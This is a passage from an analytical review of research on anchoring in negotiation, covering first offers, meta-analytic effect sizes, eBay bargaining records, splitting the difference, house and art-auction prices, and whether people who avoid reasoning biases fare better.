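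Obrecht and Agrillo cite numerous studies that link sexual overperception, men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest, with sexual coercion. This link does not show that an old bias is doing new harm, because the bias may have harmed women just as much in the past. Harm to women would not have stopped selection from favoring the bias unless it also reduced men's own reproduction. To show a mismatch, researchers would have to find that overestimating women's interest once left men with more children and no longer does. Existing studies have not measured either effect.

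## Experiments on first offers in negotiation

When two people haggle over a price, whatever one gains the other loses. If a seller opens with a high figure and the buyer ends up paying more, the buyer's anchoring has helped the seller. Experiments in which first offers work are therefore evidence that setting an anchor is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether following one is. To call anchoring an adaptive shortcut in bargaining, one would have to show that people who follow an opponent's number get something worth more than the money they give up, such as saved time, information about the object's value, or a deal that would otherwise have fallen through.

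### Going first and asking for more

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, reported three experiments in which people negotiated face to face or by e-mail. Whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better result, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that conflicted with that offer: their own target, the worst price the first mover would accept, or what the first mover would do without a deal.

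Thinking about the other side's position adds no new facts, so negotiators who had weighed the known facts properly should have had nothing to correct. Yet a little thought cancelled the effect of the first offer, which suggests that people had been giving it too much weight. The effect of concentrating on one's own target is weaker evidence of this, because it may simply make people bargain harder whatever the first offer was.

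*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combines 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. In the table, a positive *g* means that the person who made the first offer, or the more ambitious first offer, did better. The last column gives the range expected to contain 80% of true effects, because the effect varies with the kind of negotiation.

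| What they compared | Effects | Average *g* | Range of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value obtained by moving first rather than second | 80 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Value obtained by an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | 187 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
| Deals reached after an ambitious first offer | 13 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| The recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | 41 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

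By the researchers' own conversion, an effect of 0.42 means that about 60 negotiators in 100 benefit from moving first. The effect of 1.14 is harder to interpret because it depends on how far apart the experimenters set the two offers. Each additional percentage point of difference raised the effect by about 0.045, so an experimenter should expect an effect of about 1.1 when the ambitious offer is 25% higher than the moderate one, and 0.45 when it is 10% higher.

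Correcting for publication bias changes the findings considerably. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods of detecting or correcting it. For moving first, four of the methods gave corrected estimates of −0.13, −0.03, 0.10 and 0.32, and only the last differed reliably from zero. The lowest and highest came from methods that the researchers consider unreliable when results vary this widely, and the other two are close to zero. For ambitious offers, the corrected estimates were 0.32 and 0.56, the second with an interval that just includes zero, and three methods found no bias to correct. The evidence that the size of an opening offer matters is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that merely going first matters is poor.

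The corrections barely changed the estimates of the harmful effects. This is less reassuring for deals than for satisfaction, because the estimate for deals is based on 13 effects from seven studies, too few for these methods to detect much.

One good reason why going first might gain nothing on average is that the other side may know more. A seller who asks 500 for an old painting may discover that the buyer, a dealer, would have paid 2,000. For negotiations in which one side knows more than the other, Maaravi and Levy (2017) questioned the usual advice to go first in *When your anchor sinks your boat*. Petrowsky and colleagues found that the average effect on value fell from 1.17 in negotiations over a single issue to 0.71 in those over three or more.

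### Two large experiments and many artificial ones

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened by asking for $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Participants then made up to four counteroffers, and the seller rejected any below the opening demand and asked for a higher offer. The second experiment used the same design for the sale of a café, with several issues to negotiate.

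Higher opening demands led to higher counteroffers in both experiments. They also made participants expect an impasse and think worse of their future relationship with the seller. In the plant negotiation, the opening demand accounted for about 13% of the variation in first counteroffers and 32% of the variation in final ones. The figures for the café were 7% and 18%.

The design of the experiment partly explains the 32% figure. Participants who faced a demand for $21 million could end the negotiation by offering that amount. The other three demands were above the most that a buyer could pay, so those participants had to keep raising their offers without getting a deal. First counteroffers are the better measure, although participants still had no reason to offer more than $21 million to a seller who asked for that amount.

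A seller who never concedes is also an unrealistic negotiating partner, and most of the field's evidence is similarly artificial. Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, and 357 came from people who dealt with each other only once. Only six of the 90 studies were preregistered.

Many of the experiments also measured the price only in negotiations that ended in a deal. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports the Harvard professor Max Bazerman's objection that this makes aggressive openings look better than they are, and that participants may be more eager to agree than people in real negotiations. Counting failed negotiations changed the result in Kagan, Hyndman and Qi's (2026) laboratory study, *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*. When everyone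 agreed, entrepreneurs with nothing to fall back on kept about eight percentage points more of their company if they bargained with one investor rather than two. But negotiations with one investor failed more often, and once the failures were counted, the two groups' expected profits were statistically indistinguishable.

### What the buyers were thinking

The meta-analysis could not explain why first offers work, because only 11 of the 90 studies measured any psychological mechanism. Petrowsky and colleagues asked participants about eight mechanisms in their two experiments. Their analysis does not support the claim in their abstract that selective accessibility, the idea that a number brings to mind facts that fit it, explains the effect on counteroffers. The table shows how much each of three mechanisms helped explain the differences between participants' counteroffers.

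| Mechanism | Plant, first counteroffer | Café, first counteroffer | Plant, final counteroffer | Café, final counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | 33.2% | 65.3% | 19.3% | 43.6% |
| Selective accessibility | 18.5% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Seeing the seller as powerful | 30.0% | 1.1% | 44.2% | 11.9% |

Insufficient adjustment has a larger share than selective accessibility in every column. A more basic problem for selective accessibility is that higher opening demands made buyers think less about the plant's good points. Buyers who thought about those points did offer more, as the theory predicts, so any effect through this route would have lowered counteroffers, but they rose. Insufficient adjustment has the same problem, because buyers who faced higher demands were less likely to say they had stayed too close to the seller's figure.

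Petrowsky and colleagues acknowledge these reversals and suggest that someone who answers a $36 million demand with a $20 million offer has moved a long way in dollars, and feels that they have, even if the offer is still too high. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the questionnaires, which participants filled in after making their counteroffers, are a poor way to decide between two accounts of a process that people may not be able to observe in themselves.

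Perceived power was the only helpful mechanism that worked in the expected direction throughout. Higher demands made the seller seem more powerful, and buyers who thought the seller powerful offered more. Inferring power from the offer need not be a mistake.

### When it is reasonable to follow an offer

A seller usually knows things a buyer does not, such as how often a used car has broken down or whether somebody else wants it. Sellers with better goods or more customers can ask for more, so a high first offer is some evidence of quality and demand.

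Suppose that a buyer expects a bicycle to be worth 100 and the seller asks 130. If the buyer trusts the two figures equally, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 115. Now suppose that the buyer knows sellers add 20 to what they really believe. A demand for 130 then means 110, and the best estimate is 105. If the number 130 came out of a hat, it is worth nothing as evidence and the best estimate remains 100. All three cases follow one rule:

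estimate = own expectation + *w* × (offer − known inflation − own expectation)

Here *w* is the weight that the offer deserves, between 0 and 1. It is one half in the first two cases and zero in the third. For a buyer who trusted their own figure three times as much as the seller's, *w* would be one quarter, and the demand for 130, if not inflated, would raise the estimate only to 107.5.

The buyers who reach 115 and 105 would both look anchored in an experiment, although neither has made an error. To tell a reasonable buyer from a biased one, researchers have to vary how informative the number is and see whether its influence changes accordingly.

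A weakness of this argument is that the seller can anticipate the buyer's reasoning and exaggerate more. If the buyer uses a weight of one half, every 10 that the seller adds to the opening demand raises the buyer's estimate by 5. If the seller in the example had added 40, the demand for 130 would imply a value of 90 and the best estimate would be 95, so a buyer who deducted only the usual 20 would overvalue the bicycle by 10. Following an opponent's number is therefore reasonable only for someone who has a good idea of how much such opponents exaggerate, and people who buy a house once in ten years do not.

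A buyer who wants to pay as little as possible also has to estimate the lowest price the seller will accept, as well as what the item is worth. *Beyond the First Offer* (Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting, 2023) describes earlier research in which negotiators who overestimated how far the other side would give way did better than those who underestimated it. Suppose the seller of the bicycle would accept 80. A buyer who guesses 60 will offer 60, be refused and revise the guess. A buyer who guesses 95 will offer 95 and get the bicycle without learning that 80 would have been enough.

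This is a case for a useful bias of the kind error management theory describes, but it is a bias towards optimism about the other side's limit. A high opening pushes the buyer's guess up, towards the mistake that nobody corrects. If evolution or experience had fitted people's judgment to haggling, one would expect them to discount an opponent's first offer heavily. (Optimism has its own risk, since two optimists may never meet.)

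People infer what the other side wants from its offers. In the experiments of *The first-mover disadvantage*, negotiators whose opening offer showed that they wanted the same thing as the other side on some issue did worse than if they had waited. For example, if a job candidate's opening offer shows that they want to work in the city where the recruiter needs someone, the recruiter can pretend that agreeing to this is a concession and ask for a lower salary in return. Selfish negotiators exploited such openings more than cooperative ones did. When the offers covered only issues on which the two sides were opposed, negotiators who went first had the usual advantage.

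The wording of an offer can matter as much as its content. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* reports five experiments comparing opening offers, which draw attention to what the other person will receive, with opening requests, which draw attention to what they must give up. Requests made people reluctant to concede, which eliminated or reversed the first mover's advantage. A buyer who treated the opening only as evidence about the price would have no reason to react differently to the two wordings.

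### Numbers chosen by an opponent

In *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, De Haan and Linde (2022) directly varied how useful the anchor was. They ran the study at Maastricht University with 462 participants in groups of three. One person was a producer, with a private production cost between 200 and 600 points. The other two were retailers who shared the profit from reselling the product at a price between 600 and 1,100. The producer named a price, and the first retailer accepted or refused it. The second retailer had no say. If the first retailer refused, all three earned nothing.

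Before most producers named a price, the experimenters asked them whether it would be higher or lower than some number. The source of the number differed between groups. In one set of groups it was drawn at random. In a second, the second retailer chose it before learning the retail price, and in a third, the second retailer chose it after learning that price. In a fourth, the first retailer chose it, knowing the retail price and having the power to decide on the offer. A fifth set of groups had no number. All participants knew which procedure applied.

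If offers work by conveying information, neither the random number nor the number from a retailer who knew nothing should have had an effect. The effect should have been largest when the opponent chose the number. The table gives the estimated rise in the producer's price for each additional point in the number.

| Who chose the number | What they knew | Rise in price per point |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | – | 0.22 |
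| Second retailer | Not the retail price | 0.43 |
| Second retailer | The retail price | 0.33 |
| First retailer, who would answer the offer | The retail price | 0.31 |

None of the differences between the rows is statistically reliable, and the largest effect came from a person who had no information to reveal. Producers moved towards a number they knew was random, and they were no warier when the number came from someone who wanted a low price. They would also have lost nothing by ignoring the informed retailers, because the numbers those retailers chose had no detectable connection with the retail price.

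De Haan and Linde take this as strong support for anchoring and find no evidence that producers inferred anything from the numbers. The conclusion about anchoring is sound, because the best price for a producer who cares only about average earnings is 550 plus half the production cost, whatever the random number is. The finding about inference deserves more caution, because each row is based on only about 30 producers. The study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 between two rows, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of the random number.

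Producers who anchored more on three general knowledge questions, such as the distance from Oxford to Cambridge, also anchored more in the bargaining. If that is right, some people are prone to anchoring whatever the setting. But the researchers estimated each person's susceptibility from only three answers, and Weber and Röseler could not measure it reliably even with 17 questions.

Neither producers' nor retailers' profits differed reliably between the five groups, although the comparison is weak because there were so few groups of each kind. Anchoring seems not to have measurably reduced producers' profits because the retailers failed to use their numbers to push the price down. On average, producers who had received a number from the first retailer asked for 772 points, compared with 749 from those who had received none. By the estimate in the last row, a number 300 points lower would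 have cut the price by about 93 points, worth about 46 to each retailer on every deal.

So a person can have the bias without being harmed by it, as long as the opponent is an amateur. Experienced opponents may take advantage of the bias, and it is unclear whether experience protects the person receiving the offer. De Haan and Linde cite a 2015 experiment in which trading experience removed the effect of anchors, but also a 2005 meta-analysis of negotiations in which experienced participants were nearly as susceptible as others.

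### What bold openings cost

Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, looked at what happens to people who set anchors on purpose. In their first experiment, 88 pairs of Israeli students negotiated over the pharmaceutical plant. The seller could get 17 million shekels by selling it for parts, and the buyer could build a new one for 25 million, so any price in between suited both. A third of the buyers had instructions to make an extreme first offer, and to ignore the seller's opening if the seller spoke first.

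These buyers paid an average of 19.9 million, against 21.6 million for buyers without instructions. Their price was about 5.1 million below the point at which they would have walked away, compared with 3.4 million for the others. At those figures, the tactic would be worthwhile in a single deal as long as fewer than a third of negotiations failed.

The sellers' results are the ones that bear on whether anchoring is an adaptive shortcut. Sellers who faced the tactic gained about 2.9 million over stripping the plant, compared with about 4.6 million for sellers who faced ordinary buyers, a loss of more than a third. It is hard to see what they got in exchange, since both groups did better than they would have without a deal. They were also less willing to deal with the same buyer again (3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.2). In the statistical analysis, the poor price explained this reluctance, and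 the tactic itself had no additional effect.

In the second experiment, 52 business students walked around a room for 20 minutes, buying and selling computer chips. Each had 12 chips to trade and could make only one deal with any partner. Half had instructions to use the anchoring tactic. Negotiations failed 15.4% of the time when both people used it, 6.7% when only one did and 3.9% when neither did. People told to use the tactic also took longer over each negotiation and closed an average of 9.7 deals, compared with 11.3 for the others.

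Buyers who used the tactic made more on each deal, but over the whole session people with the tactic earned about 10% less than people without it. Maaravi and colleagues present this as evidence that the tactic lowers total earnings. That evidence is weak, because a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 13% of the time if the tactic had no effect. On the other hand, the people without the tactic had traded almost all of their 12 chips, so their speed might have earned them more if they had had more to sell.

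The rise in failed deals and the resentment are better established than the fall in total profit, and they agree with the meta-analysis. Both effects give people a reason to open modestly when they expect to meet again. They also offer some protection to people who are easily anchored, because an opponent who exploits them too hard risks losing their business. The recipient can also respond with an aggressive counteroffer. In two studies with about 400 people, Lipp and colleagues found that a counteroffer pulls the final price towards itself, though less strongly than a first offer does, and that an aggressive counteroffer leaves both negotiators less satisfied.

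### Time pressure and the fixed-sum assumption

If people follow an opponent's number to save time, we would expect them to rely on shortcuts more when time is short. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu tested a related idea in the two studies of *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003). The most harmful shortcut there was the assumption that one side's gain must be the other side's loss, rather than reliance on an opponent's number. That assumption is true when people haggle over price alone, but often false when they have several things to settle.

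Suppose two people are negotiating the sale of a café and have to agree on the price and the handover date. Getting their way on the price is worth 80 points to the seller and 20 to the buyer, while the date is worth 20 to the seller and 80 to the buyer. If they assume they are in conflict over everything and split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the seller gives way on the date and the buyer on the price, each gets 80. The assumption therefore leaves them 60 points worse off in total, without either of them noticing.

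De Dreu found that negotiators under high time pressure were less likely to revise this assumption as they talked, and so reached agreements that served the two sides less well. In his other study, negotiators relied more on stereotypes about their opponent when time was short. He attributed both effects to a stronger desire to settle on an answer and stop thinking.

Time pressure also has benefits. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that it made negotiators concede and cooperate more and reach agreement more often. The effect on how people negotiated was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation simple, and weaker when the opponent was tough and inflexible. Hurried negotiators may, however, accept a worse deal than was available. When price is the only issue, the two sides have no trade-offs to find that would benefit both, so haste may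 do little harm beyond shifting some money to the more patient side.

De Dreu's result fits the idea that people take shortcuts to save time better than the research on anchoring does. People were more likely to revise the fixed-sum assumption when they had longer to think, whereas Röseler and colleagues' time limits made no difference to anchoring. That does not make the assumption a sensible way to save time. In the café example, it would be sensible if finding the better deal took effort worth more than 30 points to each person. But people who believe the sum is fixed do not know there are 30 points to find, so they cannot judge whether a few more minutes of talk would be worthwhile.

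## Records of real bargaining

In most negotiation experiments, people haggle over imaginary items such as factories and bicycles, and they lose little or nothing by haggling badly. Records of actual sales avoid this weakness. The largest set comes from eBay's "Best Offer" system, in which a seller posts a price and a buyer can either pay it or propose a lower one. The two then take turns responding, with 48 hours for each reply and, at the time of the research, at most three offers each.

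Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed 88.4 million listings from 2012 and 2013, which led to 25.4 million negotiations between 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers. Unlike most sales records, the data include failed negotiations. Buyers' first offers averaged 61% of the asking price. Sellers accepted a third of these offers straight away, refused 40% and made counteroffers to the rest. Overall, 45% of the negotiations produced a deal, at an average of 73% of the asking price.

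### Effort, haste and low offers

Many buyers of the cheapest items paid the asking price without bargaining, and sellers who received an offer on these items tended to accept it at once. Both sides were more willing to go back and forth on more expensive items. Backus and colleagues conclude that each offer takes about the same effort, whatever the item is worth. People who weigh that effort against the money at stake would behave this way, so the pattern supports resource rationality, but it does not show that they stopped bargaining at the best moment.

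In the same records, buyers of used goods who later chose the slowest delivery, which suggests that they were patient, paid 6 to 7 percentage points less than other buyers, relative to the item's usual fixed price. Buyers with ten times as much bargaining experience on eBay paid about 4 points less. Neither difference was reliable for new goods, which have a better-defined market price.

Low opening offers seem to help buyers too. Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Counteroffers*, studied 26.5 million negotiations from the same records. When a buyer's first offer was one percentage point lower, the final price was about 0.8 points lower, and the negotiation was more likely to fail. Much of this apparently very strong anchoring effect on price is arithmetic. By Backus and colleagues' figures, nearly three quarters of the deals were first offers that the seller accepted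 unchanged, and in those the price equals the offer whether or not anybody anchored on it.

Teichmann and colleagues accept that such records cannot establish causes, so they added an experiment in which 213 people imagined selling a bicycle listed at $160. Those who received an offer of $80 expected to settle at about $116, and those who received $120 expected about $136. The $40 difference between the offers therefore moved the expected price by about $20. The low offer also raised the participants' estimate of the risk of failure from 34% to 59%. This is better evidence that the offer itself matters, but the sale was hypothetical.

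### Round asking prices

Researchers once attributed round asking prices, such as $200 rather than $198.50, to bias, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) reached a different view in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, which used data from millions of eBay negotiations. Compared with items at precise prices nearby, items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12% lower but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. An early draft, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015), reported that offers on the round-priced items also arrived 6 to 11 days sooner.

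Whether a seller gains from this exchange depends on how much they mind keeping the item. Suppose that a precise price would lead to a sale at 100, and that a round one lowers the sale price by 10% and raises the chance of a sale by a fifth. If the item is worth *v* to the seller unsold, the round price is better when

1.2 × (90 − *v*) > 100 − *v*

which means when *v* is below 40. Somebody clearing out a garage should choose the round price, and a dealer who can easily sell the item elsewhere should not. That difference makes the number informative. Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because it is free to send and commits nobody to anything, but buyers can trust it as long as sellers in no hurry would lose by sending it. A buyer looking for a bargain can then try the round-priced listings first, and an eager seller finds a buyer sooner, without either having to explain anything.

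The limit on *v* is sensitive to the estimates, and falls from 40 to 8 if we take the least favourable end of both published ranges. In the draft, offers were 5 to 8% lower and sales only 3 to 5% more likely. With those figures, a round price would never bring in more money, and only the time saved could justify it.

Items with round prices sold more often, which suggests that their sellers were not simply careless. Careless sellers would presumably also write poor descriptions, which should reduce sales as well as offers. Sellers who chose round prices were also more likely to accept a similar offer. This supports the view that buyers can learn something true about a seller from a round price, even if the seller chose it without thinking. Du and Lieberman (2023) found a comparable pattern in company takeovers. Bidders who opened with a round number were more likely to raise their bid later,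 but they faced fewer rival bids and closed the deal faster.

Sellers may also give information away by how long they hesitate. According to ChannelX (2025), Miruna Cotet and colleagues proposed that an eBay seller who takes a long time to reject an offer was probably tempted by it. If so, a simple rule such as a fixed minimum price has an advantage besides saving effort, because it lets a seller refuse every low offer equally fast.

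Letting bargainers send messages with their offers can help them reach agreement. In May 2016 eBay's German site began to let people bargaining on a computer, but not on a phone, attach messages to their offers. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups before and after the change and found that failed negotiations fell by 14% among those who used messages. The benefit came gradually, which suggests that people had to learn what to write.

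### Meeting in the middle

If a seller asks $200 and the buyer offers $160, a counteroffer of $180 is a midpoint offer, exactly halfway between the two. About 7% of the offers in the eBay records were midpoints, counting first offers of half the asking price, the most common opening by buyers. Recipients were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to accept a midpoint offer than its size alone would predict. For a buyer's first offer on a $100 item, choosing the midpoint raised the chance of acceptance as much as adding nearly $6 to the offer would have.

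Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the habit of splitting the difference in seven markets. For every offer that followed at least two others, they measured where it fell between the previous two.

| Market | Offers | Share at the midpoint | Rise in acceptance at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars sold between businesses, US | 33,356 | 18% | 12 points |
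| Insurance claims for injuries, US | 204,141 | 4% | 22 points |
| Street bargaining on a Spanish game show | 714 | 14% | 15 points |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 3,010 | 19% | 6 points (may be chance) |
| Houses in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 16 points (may be chance) |
| Tariff negotiations, 1950–51 | 46,985 | 17% | 7 points |
| eBay | 9,789,903 | 12% | 8 points |

The midpoint between two offers does not necessarily divide the gains equally. If the seller in the example would have taken $150 and the buyer would have paid $190, a price of $180 leaves the seller $30 better off and the buyer only $10. Keniston and colleagues suggest why the midpoint can still seem fair. A buyer who refuses $200 has shown only that the item may be worth less than $200 to them, and a seller who refuses $160 has shown only that they may want more. If both go by the refusals alone, the possible gains lie between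 $160 and $200, and $180 divides them equally. This reasoning is a heuristic in the strict sense because it ignores what the size of each offer reveals, and it takes much less work than trying to deduce the other side's true limit.

People might split the difference simply because finding a midpoint takes no thought. Keniston and colleagues object that ease would not make the other side more likely to accept, and that car dealers, insurers and trade officials, who have good reason to calculate their offers, split the difference too. A shared convention better explains why these offers are accepted more often, though people may have settled on this convention rather than another because it is easy.

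Proposing the midpoint does seem to help the proposer, at least compared with making a slightly different offer. A buyer who offers a little more than the midpoint pays more and is less likely to have the offer accepted. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), also reports that opponents are less likely to walk away from a midpoint offer. The gain to the person who accepts is less obvious. If the seller had opened at $220 instead of $200 and the buyer had still offered $160, the midpoint would have been $190 instead of $180, so half of any exaggeration ends up in the price.

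The rule is partly protected against this. On eBay, in the car trade and in insurance claims, midpoint offers were rarer when the first two offers were further apart. Injured people often open with enormous claims, and insurers seldom respond with half. The second bargainer can also exaggerate. If the first two offers are $200 and $160 and both sides keep splitting the difference, the next offers are $180, $170, $175 and so on, approaching $173.33. The second offer then counts for twice as much as the first, although few negotiations last long enough for this to matter.

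### Money that people leave behind

Comparison with a harder bargainer shows that these habits lose people both deals and money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Green and Plunkett, 2023) describes a program that learned to bargain by trial and error against simulated people modelled on the eBay records. As a buyer, it bought more often and at lower prices than people did, and as a seller, it sold more often and at higher prices.

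Most of the gain came from simple tactics. The program refused most first offers, especially generous ones, because a buyer who asks for only a small discount will often pay the full price if refused. *The Science of the Deal* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that human sellers ignore what an offer reveals about the buyer's willingness to pay and the item's appeal. This is the opposite error to anchoring on an opponent's number. When buying, the program also opened lower than humans did and bargained for longer.

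This result does not show that people bargain badly overall. On the average eBay listing, a seller who refuses an offer of 90% of the asking price stands to gain about $9 and may wait two days for an answer, so accepting at once could easily be the better choice for someone with other things to do. The test also used simulated opponents who had learned nothing about such tactics, and real buyers might stop paying full price if most sellers refused their first offer.

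### Asking prices of houses

Records from most markets are much less detailed than eBay's. Suppose two houses look identical in a sales register, but one has a new kitchen. Its owner asks $220,000 and gets $215,000, while the neighbour asks $200,000 and gets $195,000. A researcher who doesn't know about the kitchen would conclude that asking $20,000 more raises the sale price by $20,000. Because sellers choose their own asking prices, any quality that they know about but the register omits will make high asking prices appear to raise sale prices.

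Missing sales cause a different error. Suppose ten owners ask a high price. Six sell for $210,000, and the other four find no buyer and later accept $170,000 in private sales that the register omits. The average in the register is $210,000, but the ten owners received an average of $194,000. Ten neighbours who asked less and all sold for $200,000 did better, although their average in the register is lower.

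In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale avoided the problem of hidden quality by using one real house. They gave estate agents different asking prices for it, and agents who saw a higher price valued it more highly. The agents were professionals judging an ordinary property, so inexperience cannot explain the result. But Beggs and Graddy point out in *Anchoring Effects* (2009) that this was not a true market. The agents lost no money if they valued the house poorly, and a house's asking price is normally a reasonable clue to its value.

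Real home sales suggest a much smaller anchoring effect than laboratory studies generally find. In *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, Bucchianeri and Minson (2013) analysed more than 14,000 sales, which took place in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 2005 and 2009, according to The Journalist's Resource. After allowing for location, timing and the recorded features of each home, they found that overpricing by 10 to 20% raised the sale price of the average home by $117 to $163. On a $200,000 house, that is less than one cent for each extra dollar asked.

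Bucchianeri and Minson present this as evidence of anchoring and argue that neither hidden quality nor the seller's motives are likely to explain it. But a $150 difference in quality would be enough to explain an effect this small, and no register would show it. The finding is more useful as a limit on what sellers can gain by setting a high asking price. An owner with a $200,000 mortgage at 6% pays about $230 a week in interest, so one extra week on the market would wipe out the gain. Any anchoring did buyers little harm.

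### What a painting sold for last time

Beggs and Graddy accounted for hidden quality by studying paintings auctioned more than once. A painting's quality stays the same between sales, while the market for its type rises and falls. Suppose two paintings have recorded features, such as size and artist, that predict a price of $100,000 today. One last sold for $150,000 in a boom and the other for $70,000 in a slump, each matching the price its features predicted at the time. Neither earlier price is evidence of hidden quality, so a buyer has no reason to pay more for the first painting. If it still tends to sell for more, the old price is acting as an anchor.

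Beggs and Graddy report that a painting's previous sale price influences both its later auction price and the estimates that experts publish before the sale. They attribute the effect to buyers, and suggest that sellers and auctioneers either share it or expect it. This is the best field evidence that people follow a number that should no longer matter. However, it covers only paintings that sold, and owners who are reluctant to sell for less than they paid may refuse low bids.

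A larger follow-up, *Empirical evidence of anchoring and loss aversion from art auctions* (Graddy, Loewenstein and colleagues), separated that reluctance from anchoring. Anchoring mattered more for works that owners resold quickly, and reluctance to take a loss grew with the time an owner had held the work. A past price is a better guide when it is recent, so buyers seem to rely on it most when it is most informative, as they would if they were treating it as evidence of the work's value. An earlier version, *Anchoring or Loss Aversion?* (Graddy, Pownall and colleagues, 2014), also found no evidence that investors could profit from either bias. Buyers who anchor on past prices may still overpay for particular paintings.

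## Are less biased people better off, and is a useful bias rational?

People who rely on old auction prices may overpay for a few paintings without doing worse in life. If biases are useful, people who avoid them should do no better than everyone else, and perhaps worse. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people who make many classic errors with people who make few. The results conflict, partly because some researchers measure how well people reason and others measure what happens to them afterwards.

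### Who gives the textbook answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave university students a range of reasoning problems and compared their answers with their cognitive ability, as measured by the SAT, an American college admissions test. In one problem, students had to say whether "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals". It does, although the conclusion is false. In another, they had to weigh a large survey of car buyers against one friend's emotional story.

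In 2000 Stanovich and West reviewed this research. The table gives the correlations from an experiment with about 530 students. A positive figure means that students with higher SAT scores gave the textbook answer more often.

| Task | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, whether or not it is believable | 0.41 |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.38 |
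| Judging an argument separately from one's own opinion | 0.37 |
| Judging from counts of cases whether two things go together | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis without changing several things at once | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision more harshly because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | 0.17 |
| All seven combined | 0.55 |

Students who went wrong on one task also tended to go wrong on others, so momentary lapses of attention cannot explain all the errors.

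Other biases had little or no connection with ability. Overconfidence in one's general knowledge was almost unrelated to SAT scores, as was the tendency to assume that other people share one's opinions. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) later reported much the same for myside bias, the tendency to think of more arguments for one's own position than against it. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts typical correlations between intelligence and tests of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at 0.20 to 0.35, low enough for many clever people to reason badly. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) still considered it an open question whether rationality and intelligence are separate abilities.

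Stanovich and West used these patterns to judge the textbook answers as well as the students. They borrowed an idea from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1974 that people who understand a sound principle better should be more likely to accept it. If more able students give the textbook answer more often, that answer is probably right; otherwise, researchers may have chosen the wrong standard. This is a useful clue, but more able students have also had more exposure to textbooks and may be better at guessing what an examiner wants.

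The correlations are harder to use against the view that shortcuts are adaptive. Resource rationality predicts that people who find thinking easy will do more of it, so more able students should rely less on shortcuts even if everyone is using their time well. But some students with modest scores gave the textbook answer on every task, so most of the others could probably have found it too, and if a shortcut suited them, it was because it saved effort.

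### Decision skill and bad outcomes

In a 2007 study, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 adults seven decision tasks and asked which bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing away spoiled food to going bankrupt. One task tested whether people would abandon a failing investment for a better alternative. UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a page in an online catalogue of such tests, gives a correlation of 0.29 between decision skill and better outcomes.

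If both measures followed bell curves, about 59% of people with above-average skill would have above-average outcomes, compared with 41% of people with below-average skill. The skill score would account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The link is modest, but it remained after the researchers controlled for demographics, cognitive ability and decision-making style.

This is the best evidence that better decision-makers have better lives, but people reported their own misfortunes, and hardship might both cause bad outcomes and make people worse at abstract tests. The overall score also combines resistance to particular biases with general skills such as applying a rule correctly. A person might score badly without having any harmful bias, so the correlation doesn't show which biases, if any, people would be better off without.

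### What inconsistency costs

Many classic biases are inconsistencies, such as choosing differently when the same question is reworded. Economists have long warned that inconsistent people are easy to exploit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and keep swapping until the money runs out. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that this happens. They found 107 articles on these "money pumps" but no example of a person being repeatedly exploited in this way.

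They had slightly more success with preference reversals. In a well-known experiment, people consider two bets. The safe bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average, the bets pay about the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader could sell her the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

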